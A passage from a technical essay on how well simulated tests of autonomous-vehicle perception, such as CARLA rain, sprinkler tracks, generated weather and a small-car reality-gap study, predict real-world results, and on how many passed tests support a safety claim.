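This measure uses different images for each network, and the 60 that B got right may be the easiest ones. It also ignores wrong answers that become right, which Ruiz and colleagues found when they put an irrelevant object, such as a red die, in front of the main one. They therefore also calculated the share of all answers that stayed the same, right or wrong, and ConvNeXt's answers were less stable on that measure too. In Fail2Drive, as in the LANCE tests, such gains can offset some of the losses in the average.

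Pairing works best for influences that affect both images or both routes equally, such as a difficult junction or a network's general trouble with simulated graphics. It does not remove every effect of the simulator. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when its score is at least 0.5, and a real pedestrian scores 0.9 but a simulated one only 0.6. An unusual coat that lowers the score by 0.2 would make the detector miss the simulated pedestrian but not the real one. Both would have passed the reference test, so the pairing wouldn't reveal that simulation had cut the detector's margin from 0.4 to 0.1. Ruiz and colleagues partly addressed this by training their networks further on the simulated objects, and the comparison for rotated objects came out much the same. For Fail2Drive, PlanT 2.0 offers some reassurance that simulated graphics don't explain the results, since it receives no images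 and still had the largest drop.

Pairing also can't hold traffic constant once the car drives differently, because other vehicles react to it. Bulat and colleagues ran one route five times with the same seed and still got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. A difference between two single runs can therefore come from chance, and three seeds per route leave a wide margin of error for any one scenario.

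A pair isolates one cause only if its routes differ in one respect. The wall route is paired with an open road, so the two differ in the obstacle, the misleading picture and the need to stop. Bulat and colleagues made a narrower comparison by placing 14 different objects half a metre into the lane, one at a time, with about 8 metres of free road. TFv6 passed 12 of them in every run but did not pass the vending machine or the plastic chair in two of three runs each. The other models they tested passed both objects cleanly, except that BridgeDrive passed the vending machine late twice. This suggests that TFv6 reacted to what the object was rather than how much space it left. But TFv6 failed to pass in only four of 42 runs, and the objects differed in size and shape, so Bulat and colleagues say that confirming this would take more runs.

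### What the results say about real roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to driving in simulation. They say that CARLA is only partly realistic, that it is uncertain whether their results would transfer to real roads, and that testing cannot cover every rare situation. They argue, however, that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road.

That is reasonable for the models they tested, which had learned to drive in CARLA. A model that cannot stop for a wall in the simulator it was trained in is unlikely to stop for one in an unfamiliar world. It is less convincing for a model trained on real video, because unfamiliar graphics could make it fail in CARLA even if it drives well on the road. Measuring that difference requires running the same tests with a real vehicle.

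## Simulated rain compared with real rain

A simulator can leave out the effect that a test is meant to measure. Neurohr (2023) describes an example from the German Aerospace Center in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*. Neurohr ran 900 drives in CARLA to measure the effect of three possible triggering conditions in the sense of ISO 21448: poor light, a blocked view and heavy rain. In each drive, a car that relied on a front camera and a YOLOv4 detector went straight on at a three-way junction while a cyclist turned left and ignored the car's right of way. Neurohr randomized settings including the car's target speed (25 to 60 km/h), the number of parked cars (none to seven) and the weather.

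The danger measure was how hard the car had to brake to avoid the cyclist. A detector that notices the cyclist late leaves less room, so the car has to brake harder. For a condition X and a danger measure φ, the average causal effect is

ACE = E(φ | do(X = present)) − E(φ | do(X = absent))

E is an average, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of observing it. The distinction matters for data from real roads. Suppose a car needs to brake at 3 m/s² by day and 4 m/s² at night, whether or not it rains. If 80% of the rainy drives and 20% of the dry ones are at night, the average is 3.8 m/s² in rain and 3.2 m/s² in dry weather, so rain seems to add 0.6 m/s². Comparing rainy and dry drives separately for day and night shows the correct effect, 0.

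| Comparison | Average causal effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Low light against bright light | +0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| Blocked view against clear view | +2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Heavy rain against little rain | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The differences and ratios imply that poor light raised the braking needed from about 3.0 to 3.9 m/s², and that a blocked view raised it from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². Rain apparently did not change it. Neurohr attributes this to CARLA not implementing the effect of rain, so the last row is evidence of a flaw in the simulation, not that the car handles rain well.

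### How a missing effect looks like a pass

If an edit T does nothing, then T(x) = x, so an invariance test gives a distance of 0 between the two outputs for every model, including one that would fail in real rain. Someone who saw only the last row could therefore easily mistake the result for invariance to rain. Heavy rain also makes driving harder, so a complete lack of effect should have raised suspicion.

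Neurohr's remark goes further than CARLA's documentation. Scenic, a language for writing driving scenarios, repeats CARLA's description of the rain setting as affecting only the ordinary colour camera. Neurohr's car had such a camera, so drawn rain could in principle have appeared in its detector's input. We can't tell from the −0.03 whether the detector coped with the drawn rain, the rain was too faint to matter, or the images contained no rain.

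Two checks would show how closely simulated rain matches real rain. The first is to record the same drive with and without rain and compare the camera images directly. The second is to run a detector that is known to fail in real rain. If it does as well in simulated rain as in dry weather, the simulated rain is too mild to be a useful test.

Even with realistic rain, an average causal effect near zero would not show that the model is invariant to rain, because rain can make the car brake harder in some drives and less in others, and these effects can cancel out. Measuring the flip rate would reveal this, but it requires pairs of drives that differ only in the rain, and each of Neurohr's 900 drives had its own random settings.

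### Which effects of rain the tools reproduce

Rain blurs a camera's image, changes the contrast and brightness of objects and their edges, and leaves drops on the lens. Raindrops scatter and absorb some of a lidar's laser light, so objects return weaker echoes, and the drops can appear as false points. Rain affects radar less, according to the review of earlier experiments in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), but it still weakens the radar signal and adds clutter.

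CARLA has changed since Neurohr's drives, but mostly in how things look. *Release 0.10.0* (2024) moved the simulator to a newer graphics engine. The current source code, in *Weather.h*, attaches falling rain to each camera and adds an effect on the lens, but has nothing comparable for lidar or radar. According to the documentation page *1st. World and client*, the weather settings don't affect physics, so a simulated road is no more slippery in a storm.

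Two other tools change only the picture. The first, a simple overlay, applies a fixed formula to an existing image. *FACTOR* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses an overlay for weather, together with changes to brightness, contrast, blur, noise and texture, and treats any resulting change in a detector's output as reliance on something that shouldn't matter. That is reasonable for light rain, but not for rain heavy enough to hide the object. The second tool, Cosmos Transfer, is an NVIDIA model that turns simulator output into new video according to a text prompt.

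| Effect of real rain | CARLA's rain setting | Overlay by formula | Cosmos Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaks and lower contrast in the image | Yes | Yes, if the formula adds them | Yes, in an unknown amount |
| Drops on the lens | Yes | Only if the formula adds them | Only if the model draws them |
| Weaker lidar echoes, false points | No | No | No |
| Radar clutter and signal loss | No | No | No |
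| Less grip on the road | No | No | No |

Some other simulators model more of rain's effects. In monoDrive, the rain setting also weakens the lidar signal. Ansys' *AVxcelerate Sensors Release Notes* describe physics-based rain, added in version 2026 R1, that interacts with the scene and its lighting, but it is meant for camera tests.

A system that combines a camera with lidar could therefore pass a rain test in CARLA because its lidar data stayed as clean as in dry weather. An engineer might conclude that lidar makes the system robust to rain, even though the simulator did not model the effect of rain on lidar.

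### A stop sign in 243 kinds of weather

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used CARLA's camera weather on a much larger scale at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph and used three values each for cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction, giving 3⁵ = 243 weather conditions. They combined each condition with four levels of obstruction, from objects hiding none of the sign to objects hiding it severely, for a total of 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more obstacles, such as trees and graffiti.

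Five detectors, including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, searched each image for the sign. The test required their average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres, and to stay at least that high afterwards. The researchers also recorded how much the five detectors disagreed. Fog and a low sun had the largest effect of the weather settings.

Four of the detailed examples have the same obstacle, a parked ambulance that partly hides the sign. Rain at 67% means two thirds of the maximum in the CARLA simulator, whose rain scale has no physical unit.

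| Weather | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | About 0 | Just under 13.6 m |
| Rain at 67%, some cloud, day | About 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Rain at 67%, night | Close to 0 | About 12.6 m |
| Rain and fog at 33%, heavy cloud, night | Close to 0 | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance seems to account for nearly all of the delay in the second row, while rain accounts for a metre or two, which is about a tenth of a second at this speed. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of the two, but it is almost as bad in the first row, which has no rain. Neurohr's results had the same pattern, with a large effect from the blocked view and little or none from rain. Both experiments used CARLA, however, so their agreement may come from the simulator. Vassilev and colleagues say that its weather is notably simplified and that its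 cameras produce clear images even at high speed.

The stopping distance is a bigger problem for the rain results. Vassilev and colleagues calculate it in metres as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second at 30 mph, this gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Yet they used the dry-road distance in every scenario, to keep the comparisons simple. A detector that becomes confident at 30 metres in heavy simulated rain would pass, and on a wet road with that little grip, the car would run past the sign.

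Friction also affects how to interpret Neurohr's result. A car can't brake harder than about f × 9.8 m/s², which is 7.4 m/s² on the dry road and 2.5 m/s² on the wet one, where f = 0.25. The braking needed averaged about 3 m/s² even in good light, so rain could turn an easy stop into a collision even if it had no effect on the detector or the braking needed. However, 0.25 is low for wet asphalt. With f = 0.6, the top of the range that Vassilev and colleagues give for wet or icy roads, the car could still brake at 5.9 m/s².

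In a real-world test for comparison with the simulation, a car drove towards a stop sign twice, with a person partly blocking the sign. At 10 mph, the detectors' average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. While confidence was near zero, all five detectors agreed because they all missed the sign, so agreement between models does not show that they are right.

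Vassilev and colleagues conclude that these drives confirm the simulation's findings. That is fair for blocked views, because the sudden loss of confidence and the late detection had both appeared in CARLA. But they report no rain or fog in either real drive, so only the simulator supports their claims about weather.

### Real water from a sprinkler

Engineers at test sites avoid part of the problem by spraying real water over a track, where the drops hit physical sensors. They can repeat the rain whenever they like, and they usually describe it by its nominal intensity, the millimetres per hour that the equipment is set to produce.

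The rain rate set at a test facility can differ greatly from the rate it produces. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from the European ROADVIEW project. At CARISSMA, a site in Germany, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h on average. At PAVIN, a site in France, settings of 17, 50, 101 and 175 mm/h produced about 19, 39, 83 and 139 mm/h. A detector tested at the 50 mm/h setting would therefore have faced about a quarter more rain at PAVIN than at CARISSMA.

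Even an accurate rainfall rate in millimetres per hour measures only how much water falls, not the size of the drops. One drop 2 mm across holds as much water as eight drops of 1 mm, but the eight block twice as much of a laser beam. Small drops also fall more slowly, so at the same rainfall rate more of them are in the air at any moment. Xia and colleagues found that their sprinkler produced many more small, slow drops than natural rain does. Such differences may explain why, in an earlier experiment at PAVIN, a lidar got fewer points from a target as the rain increased but recovered some of them at 120 mm/h. The researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles.

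Xia and colleagues therefore calculate which natural rainfall a sprayed track most resembles. They collected more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain in Zhengzhou, China, over a year, with intensities up to 20 mm/h. A laser instrument sorted the drops in each sample by 32 sizes and 32 speeds. They then took the same measurements at 45 points under three sprinkler nozzles, in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, with the equipment set to "drizzle". Their method compares six parallel paths along the track:

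1. For each point on a path, find real samples with nearly the same intensity and average them.
2. Score how similar the sprayed drops are to that average, with penalties for combinations of size and speed that the real samples don't contain and for large differences in number. A perfect match scores 1.
3. Average the intensities along the path, giving each point its score as a weight.
4. Estimate the uncertainty from the variation along the path, then enlarge it if the drops are unrealistic or if a lidar responds differently than in real rain.

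The third step gives the equivalent rainfall:

equivalent rainfall = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Rᵢ is the intensity at point i and wᵢ is its score. Suppose three points have intensities of 6, 10 and 20 mm/h and scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 12 mm/h, but the equivalent rainfall is 8.9 mm/h because the heaviest spray is so unlike rain that it gets little weight.

| Path | Ordinary average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
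|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

A single setting thus produced rain of 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h, depending on where in one lane the target stood. If two teams tested the same detector in "drizzle" on Paths II and V respectively, one might find that it fails and the other that it passes, even if both measured correctly.

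For the lidar check in the fourth step, Xia and colleagues placed a dummy 20 metres from the sensor and recorded the number and brightness of the points returned from it. They compared these readings with 728 recordings of real rain made with the same lidar model and type of dummy. On Paths II and III, the readings were near or below the bottom of the range for real rain. On Path V, which had the most realistic drops, the lidar returned far more points than in real rain, and the uncertainty rose from 0.38 to 0.87. Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI, where the rain is steady and the lidar responds much as it does outdoors.

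The method is a clear improvement on a nominal figure, but the recommended paths score only 0.43 and 0.46 for realism. The uncertainty also depends on factors the researchers chose, so ± 0.31 isn't an ordinary margin of error. Standard measures of how evenly the rain falls led to the same two paths without this calculation, so a test site without a year of rain data could start with those measures. However, they can't provide the equivalent rainfall, which an engineer needs to say which weather a result applies to.

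Xia and colleagues measured the raw lidar data and did not test any detectors. A detector might recognise a person from half the usual points or fail because of a few false ones, so their results don't show whether a pedestrian detector would miss the same people in sprinkler rain as in natural rain of the same equivalent intensity. That comparison seems feasible because the 728 recordings also include camera and radar data. Xia and colleagues left cameras out of their own check because light, exposure and background affect a camera's readings too much.

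### Rain from a text prompt

Generative models can add weather to scenes that would be impossible to build at a test site. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025) announced a connection to Cosmos Transfer, which lets users change the weather, lighting, buildings and vehicles in simulator output by typing a description. NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* describes such models as tools for training and validating self-driving vehicles.

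Unlike the photo editors that LANCE and similar tests use, Cosmos Transfer generates video to fit a prompt and a set of maps of the scene. According to VentureBeat's *Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer1 makes robot training freakishly realistic and that changes everything*, its inputs can include a map of which object each pixel belongs to, a map of distances, and the outlines in the image. A simulator can supply all of these exactly. Because the video fits the maps, a stop sign should stay where it was while rain appears around it.

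This control may make the simulated rain too easy for the detector. Real rain blurs edges, but a generator that follows the outlines of a dry scene may draw a crisp sign in a downpour. A detector could then pass because the generator kept the edges sharp. Relaxing the control would allow more realistic blurring, but it would also let the generator change the sign. Rasal and colleagues describe the same trade-off for edited photographs.

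The label is also less precise than at a test site, because a prompt such as "heavy rain" doesn't specify millimetres per hour and the result may differ from one video to the next. CARLA's *AI Rendering* describes the output as "hyper-realistic", but a video that looks real to a person can still differ from a real camera's recording in ways that affect a detector.

Xia and colleagues distinguish two ways to check simulated conditions against reality. A direct check compares the conditions themselves, as they did with drop sizes. For generated video, this would mean comparing image statistics such as contrast, sharpness and colour with those of real recordings in rain. An indirect check compares how a system behaves in simulated and real conditions. They cite S2R-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that tests perception systems on normal data, real sensor disturbances and simulated disturbances.

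An indirect check suits an invariance test better because the test's claim is about the detector's output. Engineers could film a route with 200 signs on a dry day and again in measured rain, then generate rain from the dry video and run the detector on all three recordings. Suppose it finds every sign on the dry day, misses 20 in real rain and misses 20 in generated rain. If only five of the missed signs are the same, the generated rain is a poor guide to which signs the detector will miss, even though the totals match. Differences in light and traffic between the two days could account for some of the mismatch, so the engineers should also film a second dry day to learn how much the results vary without rain. The check would cover only the camera, and only rain about as heavy as on the day of filming.

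## A small car tested in simulation and on a real track

To find out whether a simulated result holds in reality, an engineer has to run the same driving system in both. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle that researchers often use in place of a full-size one. They built a digital copy of the car and its indoor tracks, then tested each driving system in up to four modes:

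| Mode | Car | Camera and depth data |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Real car, simulated sensors | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

A motion-capture system located the real car 100 times a second, so the simulator could keep its virtual camera where the real one was. In mixed reality, the program drew only the obstacles and laid them over the real camera image. For depth, it kept the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces at each pixel.

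### A camera network and a lidar system

The camera network, Dave-2, turns each image directly into driving commands. The researchers trained it on 50 laps they recorded with the real car and obstacles in various places. All the laps were in one room, so the network could easily have learned to rely on the room's scenery as well as on the lane.

The modular system has separate parts for perception, planning and control. A depth sensor serving as the car's lidar measures distances up to 5 metres. A fixed algorithm clusters neighbouring points and treats each cluster as an obstacle. A planner then picks a path around the obstacles, and a controller steers along it. Since the perception part isn't trained, it can't learn a shortcut, but it still depends on the sensor's measurements.

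Both systems drove an easy track with two obstacles on straight sections, and a harder one in the same room with an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. They also drove in a second, larger room with a cluttered background, a different floor colour, narrower lane lines and no centre line. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. The table shows the number of failed runs.

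| System and track | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, harder track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
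| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

### Simulation erred in both directions

The unfamiliar room is the closest thing here to an invariance test. The camera network drove the simulated copy of that room without a failure, as it had the easy track, so a tester would have concluded that it didn't depend on the room. In the real room it left the track in all three runs, after covering about 37% of the course on average. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's static visuals hid the change of scenery. The familiar and unfamiliar rooms also had different lane lines and track shapes, so the real failures don't show that the background alone caused them.

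On the harder track the error went the other way, and the four modes help to explain why. The network failed every simulated run. It still failed every run when the real car replaced the simulated one but the images stayed simulated. With real images and virtual obstacles, it passed every time. The simulated images therefore caused the failures, not the simulated car's movements, although those were inaccurate too (its turning radius to the left was 45% too small). The network probably had trouble with simulated images because it had learned only from real ones.

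*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls these two errors false confidence, when a simulator hides a real failure, and false alarms, when it produces failures that don't happen in reality. One simulator produced both errors for the same network, so an engineer couldn't have corrected the results by assuming the simulator was generally too harsh or too lenient.

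### What the true obstacle positions isolate

The modular system never failed in simulation on the harder track, but on the real track it hit an obstacle in two of the eight runs and left the lane in two others. To find the cause, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the perception part and gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The system then passed all eight runs in simulation and all eight on the real track.

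The planner and controller could therefore handle the track on the real car, and the failures came from perception. The researchers attribute them to obstacles that appeared late in the lidar data. The problem did not show up in simulation because the simulated sensor's data was ideal. With perception bypassed, the Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back.

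This diagnosis was possible because a tester can swap correct positions into the modular system, which can't be done with Dave-2. A simulated test can mislead if the simulator gives the planner perfect positions, because it then leaves out the part that failed. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, permits idealised perception in its virtual-testing procedure, according to the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues. That's reasonable for judging how a car plans and brakes, but the small car would have passed such a test all eight times.

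### Why mixed images matched best

Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the real world in all six rows of the table. On the harder track, the modular system also collided at the same place in both settings, and left the lane at slightly different places. With simulated sensors, the real car failed twice, but hit a different obstacle. An engineer who looked only at the count would have thought this mode had found half of the failures, and would have investigated the wrong spot.

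The images fit this pattern. On an index where 1 means identical, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 for similarity to the real images, and mixed images scored 0.93. Much of that difference arises because most of a mixed image comes from the real camera. The virtual part was less accurate. When two virtual obstacles stood 40 centimetres away, their outlines overlapped those of the real ones by 0.75 out of 1, but at 160 centimetres the overlap was only 0.29.

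Mixed reality suits invariance tests that add something, such as a poster beside the road or an unusual object on the pavement. It is less useful for tests that change the scenery, because the scenery comes from the real camera.

### How far the small car's results reach

The differences between modes are unlikely to be due to chance, even though there were few runs. If the modular system had been equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all four of its failures would have occurred in the real runs only about 4% of the time. The same calculation gives 5% for the camera network in the unfamiliar room and about 0.4% on the harder track. Passing results are weaker evidence, because a system with a high failure rate could still complete three runs, or even eight, without failing.

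All of these runs were also repeats on three indoor layouts. A car this size doesn't reproduce the weight or suspension of a real one, and a network trained in a single room is especially vulnerable to a change of room. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that the simple tracks and the simulator's limited graphics may have enlarged the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

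### Evidence from full-size cars and other robots

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) found good transfer with the same type of camera network in a full-size Volkswagen on a 450-metre street in Munich. The real car completed all three runs. In plain CARLA images of a reconstructed street, the network failed all three, after about a fifth of the route. It completed all three when the team rebuilt the images from the car's own recordings with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that a program can draw from new viewpoints.

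This is encouraging, but only for testing whether the car completes the route. The simulated car's path lay outside the driving corridor 67% of the time, by about half a metre on average, while the real car never left it. An invariance test with a tight tolerance on the path would need a closer match between simulated and real driving. Since the real car never failed, the experiment couldn't show whether the rebuilt images would reveal a failure, a harder check that the small car's mixed images passed.

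In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested noise patches in a wheeled robot's camera images, first in simulation and then on the physical robot. Of the patches that caused a failure in simulation, 95% also did so on the real robot. But simulation missed a third of the patches that made the real robot fail, so a simulated pass couldn't rule out a real failure. Simulated failures were a less reliable warning for the small car's camera network, since all five on the harder track were false alarms.

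*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) supports a different use of simulation, which is ranking versions of a driving model. It describes a simulator built on a network that generates driving scenes, which its developers used to compare six versions. The ranking matched the one from real-vehicle tests for both hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84 (presumably negative because a better simulated score goes with fewer real incidents). The evidence is limited because the developers tested their own product and compared only six versions. Even a correct ranking doesn't make a pass in simulation reliable, because a simulator that missed half of every version's failures could rank all six correctly and still approve one that should fail.

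Another approach is to compare simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as genuine only if it occurs in three different simulators. This should remove some false alarms but does little about false confidence. If none of the three simulators renders the clutter of an unfamiliar room, the network may pass in all of them. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note in their survey that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with physical results.

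### What researchers measure and what companies do

The survey covers 235 studies selected from 4,195 publications. It comes from the same research group as the small-car experiment and *Cam2Sim*, so the three aren't independent sources. Most of the studies measured resemblance, with 107 comparing sensor data or perception and 96 comparing the system's behaviour or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight of those reported a rate of passes or human takeovers.

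So there is much more evidence about how alike simulation and reality look than about how often they produce the same test result. More realistic images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test near the braking limit. The survey recommends paired simulated and physical runs, with a table that counts all four outcomes (pass in both, fail in both, and the two kinds of disagreement). It also recommends reporting false confidence and false alarms separately, because false confidence can leave a dangerous fault in the car, while false alarms mostly waste engineers' time.

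Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. The practitioners said a simulator could be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception, which they found particularly hard to simulate because of shadows, reflections and the sensors themselves. This fits what happened to the modular car. The practitioners described ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but no established method for deciding when the tested scenarios are realistic or complete enough. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry.

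### When a simulated pass can stand for a real one

The most direct remedy is to repeat a small random sample of the simulated tests in reality and use the differences to correct the rest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did this for robot arms. Applied to an invariance test, the correction is

real flip rate ≈ simulated flip rate + average of (real flip − simulated flip) over the paired scenes

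where a flip counts as 1 and no flip as 0. Suppose engineers change the scenery behind a stop sign in 2,000 simulated scenes, and the detector's output flips in 3% of them. They then carry out 100 of the changes in reality, with a sign on a portable post, and find five real flips where the simulator had produced two. The difference is 3 percentage points, so the estimate of the real flip rate is 6%, twice the simulated figure.

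The correction removes the simulator's average bias however poor the simulator is, provided the scenes are drawn at random from the conditions the claim covers. A good simulator makes the estimate more precise. Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer physical trials for similar certainty, but the simulator didn't help when the gap between simulation and reality was too large.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for a closely related method. If ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results, and simulated runs are plentiful, then n paired runs are worth about

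n / (1 − ρ²)

real runs without a simulator. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 pairs are worth about 526 real runs, and at 0.5 only 133. In one of their tests, 138 real drives through intersections, each paired with a simulated copy, and 781 further simulated drives gave as precise an average as 807 real drives would have. The correlation was 0.995. For a four-legged robot it was 0.07, and the simulator barely helped.

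The 0.995 correlation is weaker evidence of invariance than it looks, because it is for the distance to the nearest vehicle, which varies between intersections. A simulator that rebuilds each intersection from a recorded drive will reproduce much of that variation, whether or not it reproduces the effect of new scenery on the detector. Engineers who want to claim invariance need to check whether the output flips in the same scenes in simulation and in reality. Moving the small car's camera network from the easy track to the unfamiliar room completely changed the result in reality but had no effect in simulation.

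Luo and colleagues also point out that their method estimates averages, while safety often depends on rare failures. They add that it assumes representative samples, but real test drives tend to favour interesting or dangerous scenes. If all the real swaps took place in dry daylight, the correction would hold for those conditions but would not settle the doubts about simulated rain.

Engineers should also use pairs for the check that are different from the recordings they used to build or tune the simulator. Images rebuilt from one Munich street may match that street well but the next one badly. The United Nations guidelines on testing automated vehicles similarly recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extension to scenarios beyond those compared.

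The evidence can also become outdated, because retraining the driving model, changing the camera or updating the simulator can change which differences matter. The engineers then need new pairs for the claims that the update affects. The real runs should use the network in the form that runs on the car. One practitioner whom Song and colleagues interviewed said that a model can behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it for the vehicle's computer.

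## How many passed tests support which claim

Even if simulated fog looked exactly like real fog, passing every test could show very little. How much it shows depends on how much change the engineers tolerated and how many independent tests they ran. The stop-sign detector from the ISO/PAS 8800 example, tested in fog, illustrates both.

### What counts as a change

Suppose the engineers record five approaches to stop signs at 30 mph, then run the detector on each recording with and without simulated haze. The detector reports a sign when its confidence is at least 0.5. In this invented data, the confidence and position come from the frame at 50 metres. The last column is the braking needed if the car starts braking when the detector first reports the sign.

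| Sign | Confidence, clear → haze | Shift in position | Distance at first report | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.1 m | 80 → 80 m | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| B | 0.92 → 0.71 | 0.3 m | 80 → 70 m | 1.1 → 1.3 |
| C | 0.88 → 0.60 | 0.9 m | 80 → 60 m | 1.1 → 1.5 |
| D | 0.55 → 0.48 | no box in haze | 60 → 49 m | 1.5 → 1.8 |
| E | 0.81 → 0.30 | no box in haze | 80 → 25 m | 1.1 → 3.6 |

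The flip rate for these five signs depends heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Signs that flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence changes by at most 0.05 | B, C, D, E | 80% |
| Position shifts by at most 0.5 m | C, D, E | 60% |
| Confidence changes by at most 0.25 | C, E | 40% |
| Same label | D, E | 40% |
| Braking stays at or below 3 m/s² | E | 20% |

The engineers should choose the tolerance, like the texture filter, before the test, and base it on the distance the car needs to stop. A car at 30 mph that brakes at 3 m/s² takes 30 metres to stop. First detecting sign D at 49 metres instead of 60 therefore leaves plenty of room, but first detecting it at 25 metres would be too late. If a wet road allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 36 metres to stop. Reaction time adds to both stopping distances.

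The tolerance for position can come from the requirement that the detector place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. If its error in clear images is never more than 0.7 metres, the detector still meets the requirement after a shift of up to 0.5 metres. A tolerance on the overlap between the two boxes is a poor substitute. If a sign is 0.75 metres wide, a box 0.8 metres to one side doesn't overlap it but still meets the requirement. Boxes can also overlap heavily and fail the requirement if the system estimates distance from the height of the box. When a sign at 80 metres is 10 pixels tall and the box is 11 pixels tall, the estimate is 73 metres, an error of 7 metres, although the overlap is 0.83.

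Confidence is the least suitable measure for testing a detector in fog. Burton lists calibration among the properties that a safety requirement may cover. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of its detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Detectors make more mistakes in fog, so a well-calibrated one should become less confident, and a tight limit on how much confidence may change would penalise it for that. Such a limit makes sense only if a later part of the system uses the confidence, and then that part's needs should determine the limit.

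### What a clean result is worth

If the detector misses a share p of all frames, the chance that it misses none of n independent frames is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One of the small car's two systems completed three clean simulated runs and the other completed eight, but both then failed on the real track. For larger numbers of clean runs, 3/n is a good approximation of the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, where n is the number of runs.

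The stop-sign requirement allows the detector to miss 5% of frames, so it takes 59 clean frames to support it. A single miss then fails the test, even though the requirement allows some misses. A longer test can permit a few misses and still support the same claim, and it is fairer to a good detector:

| Frames | Misses allowed | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
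| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

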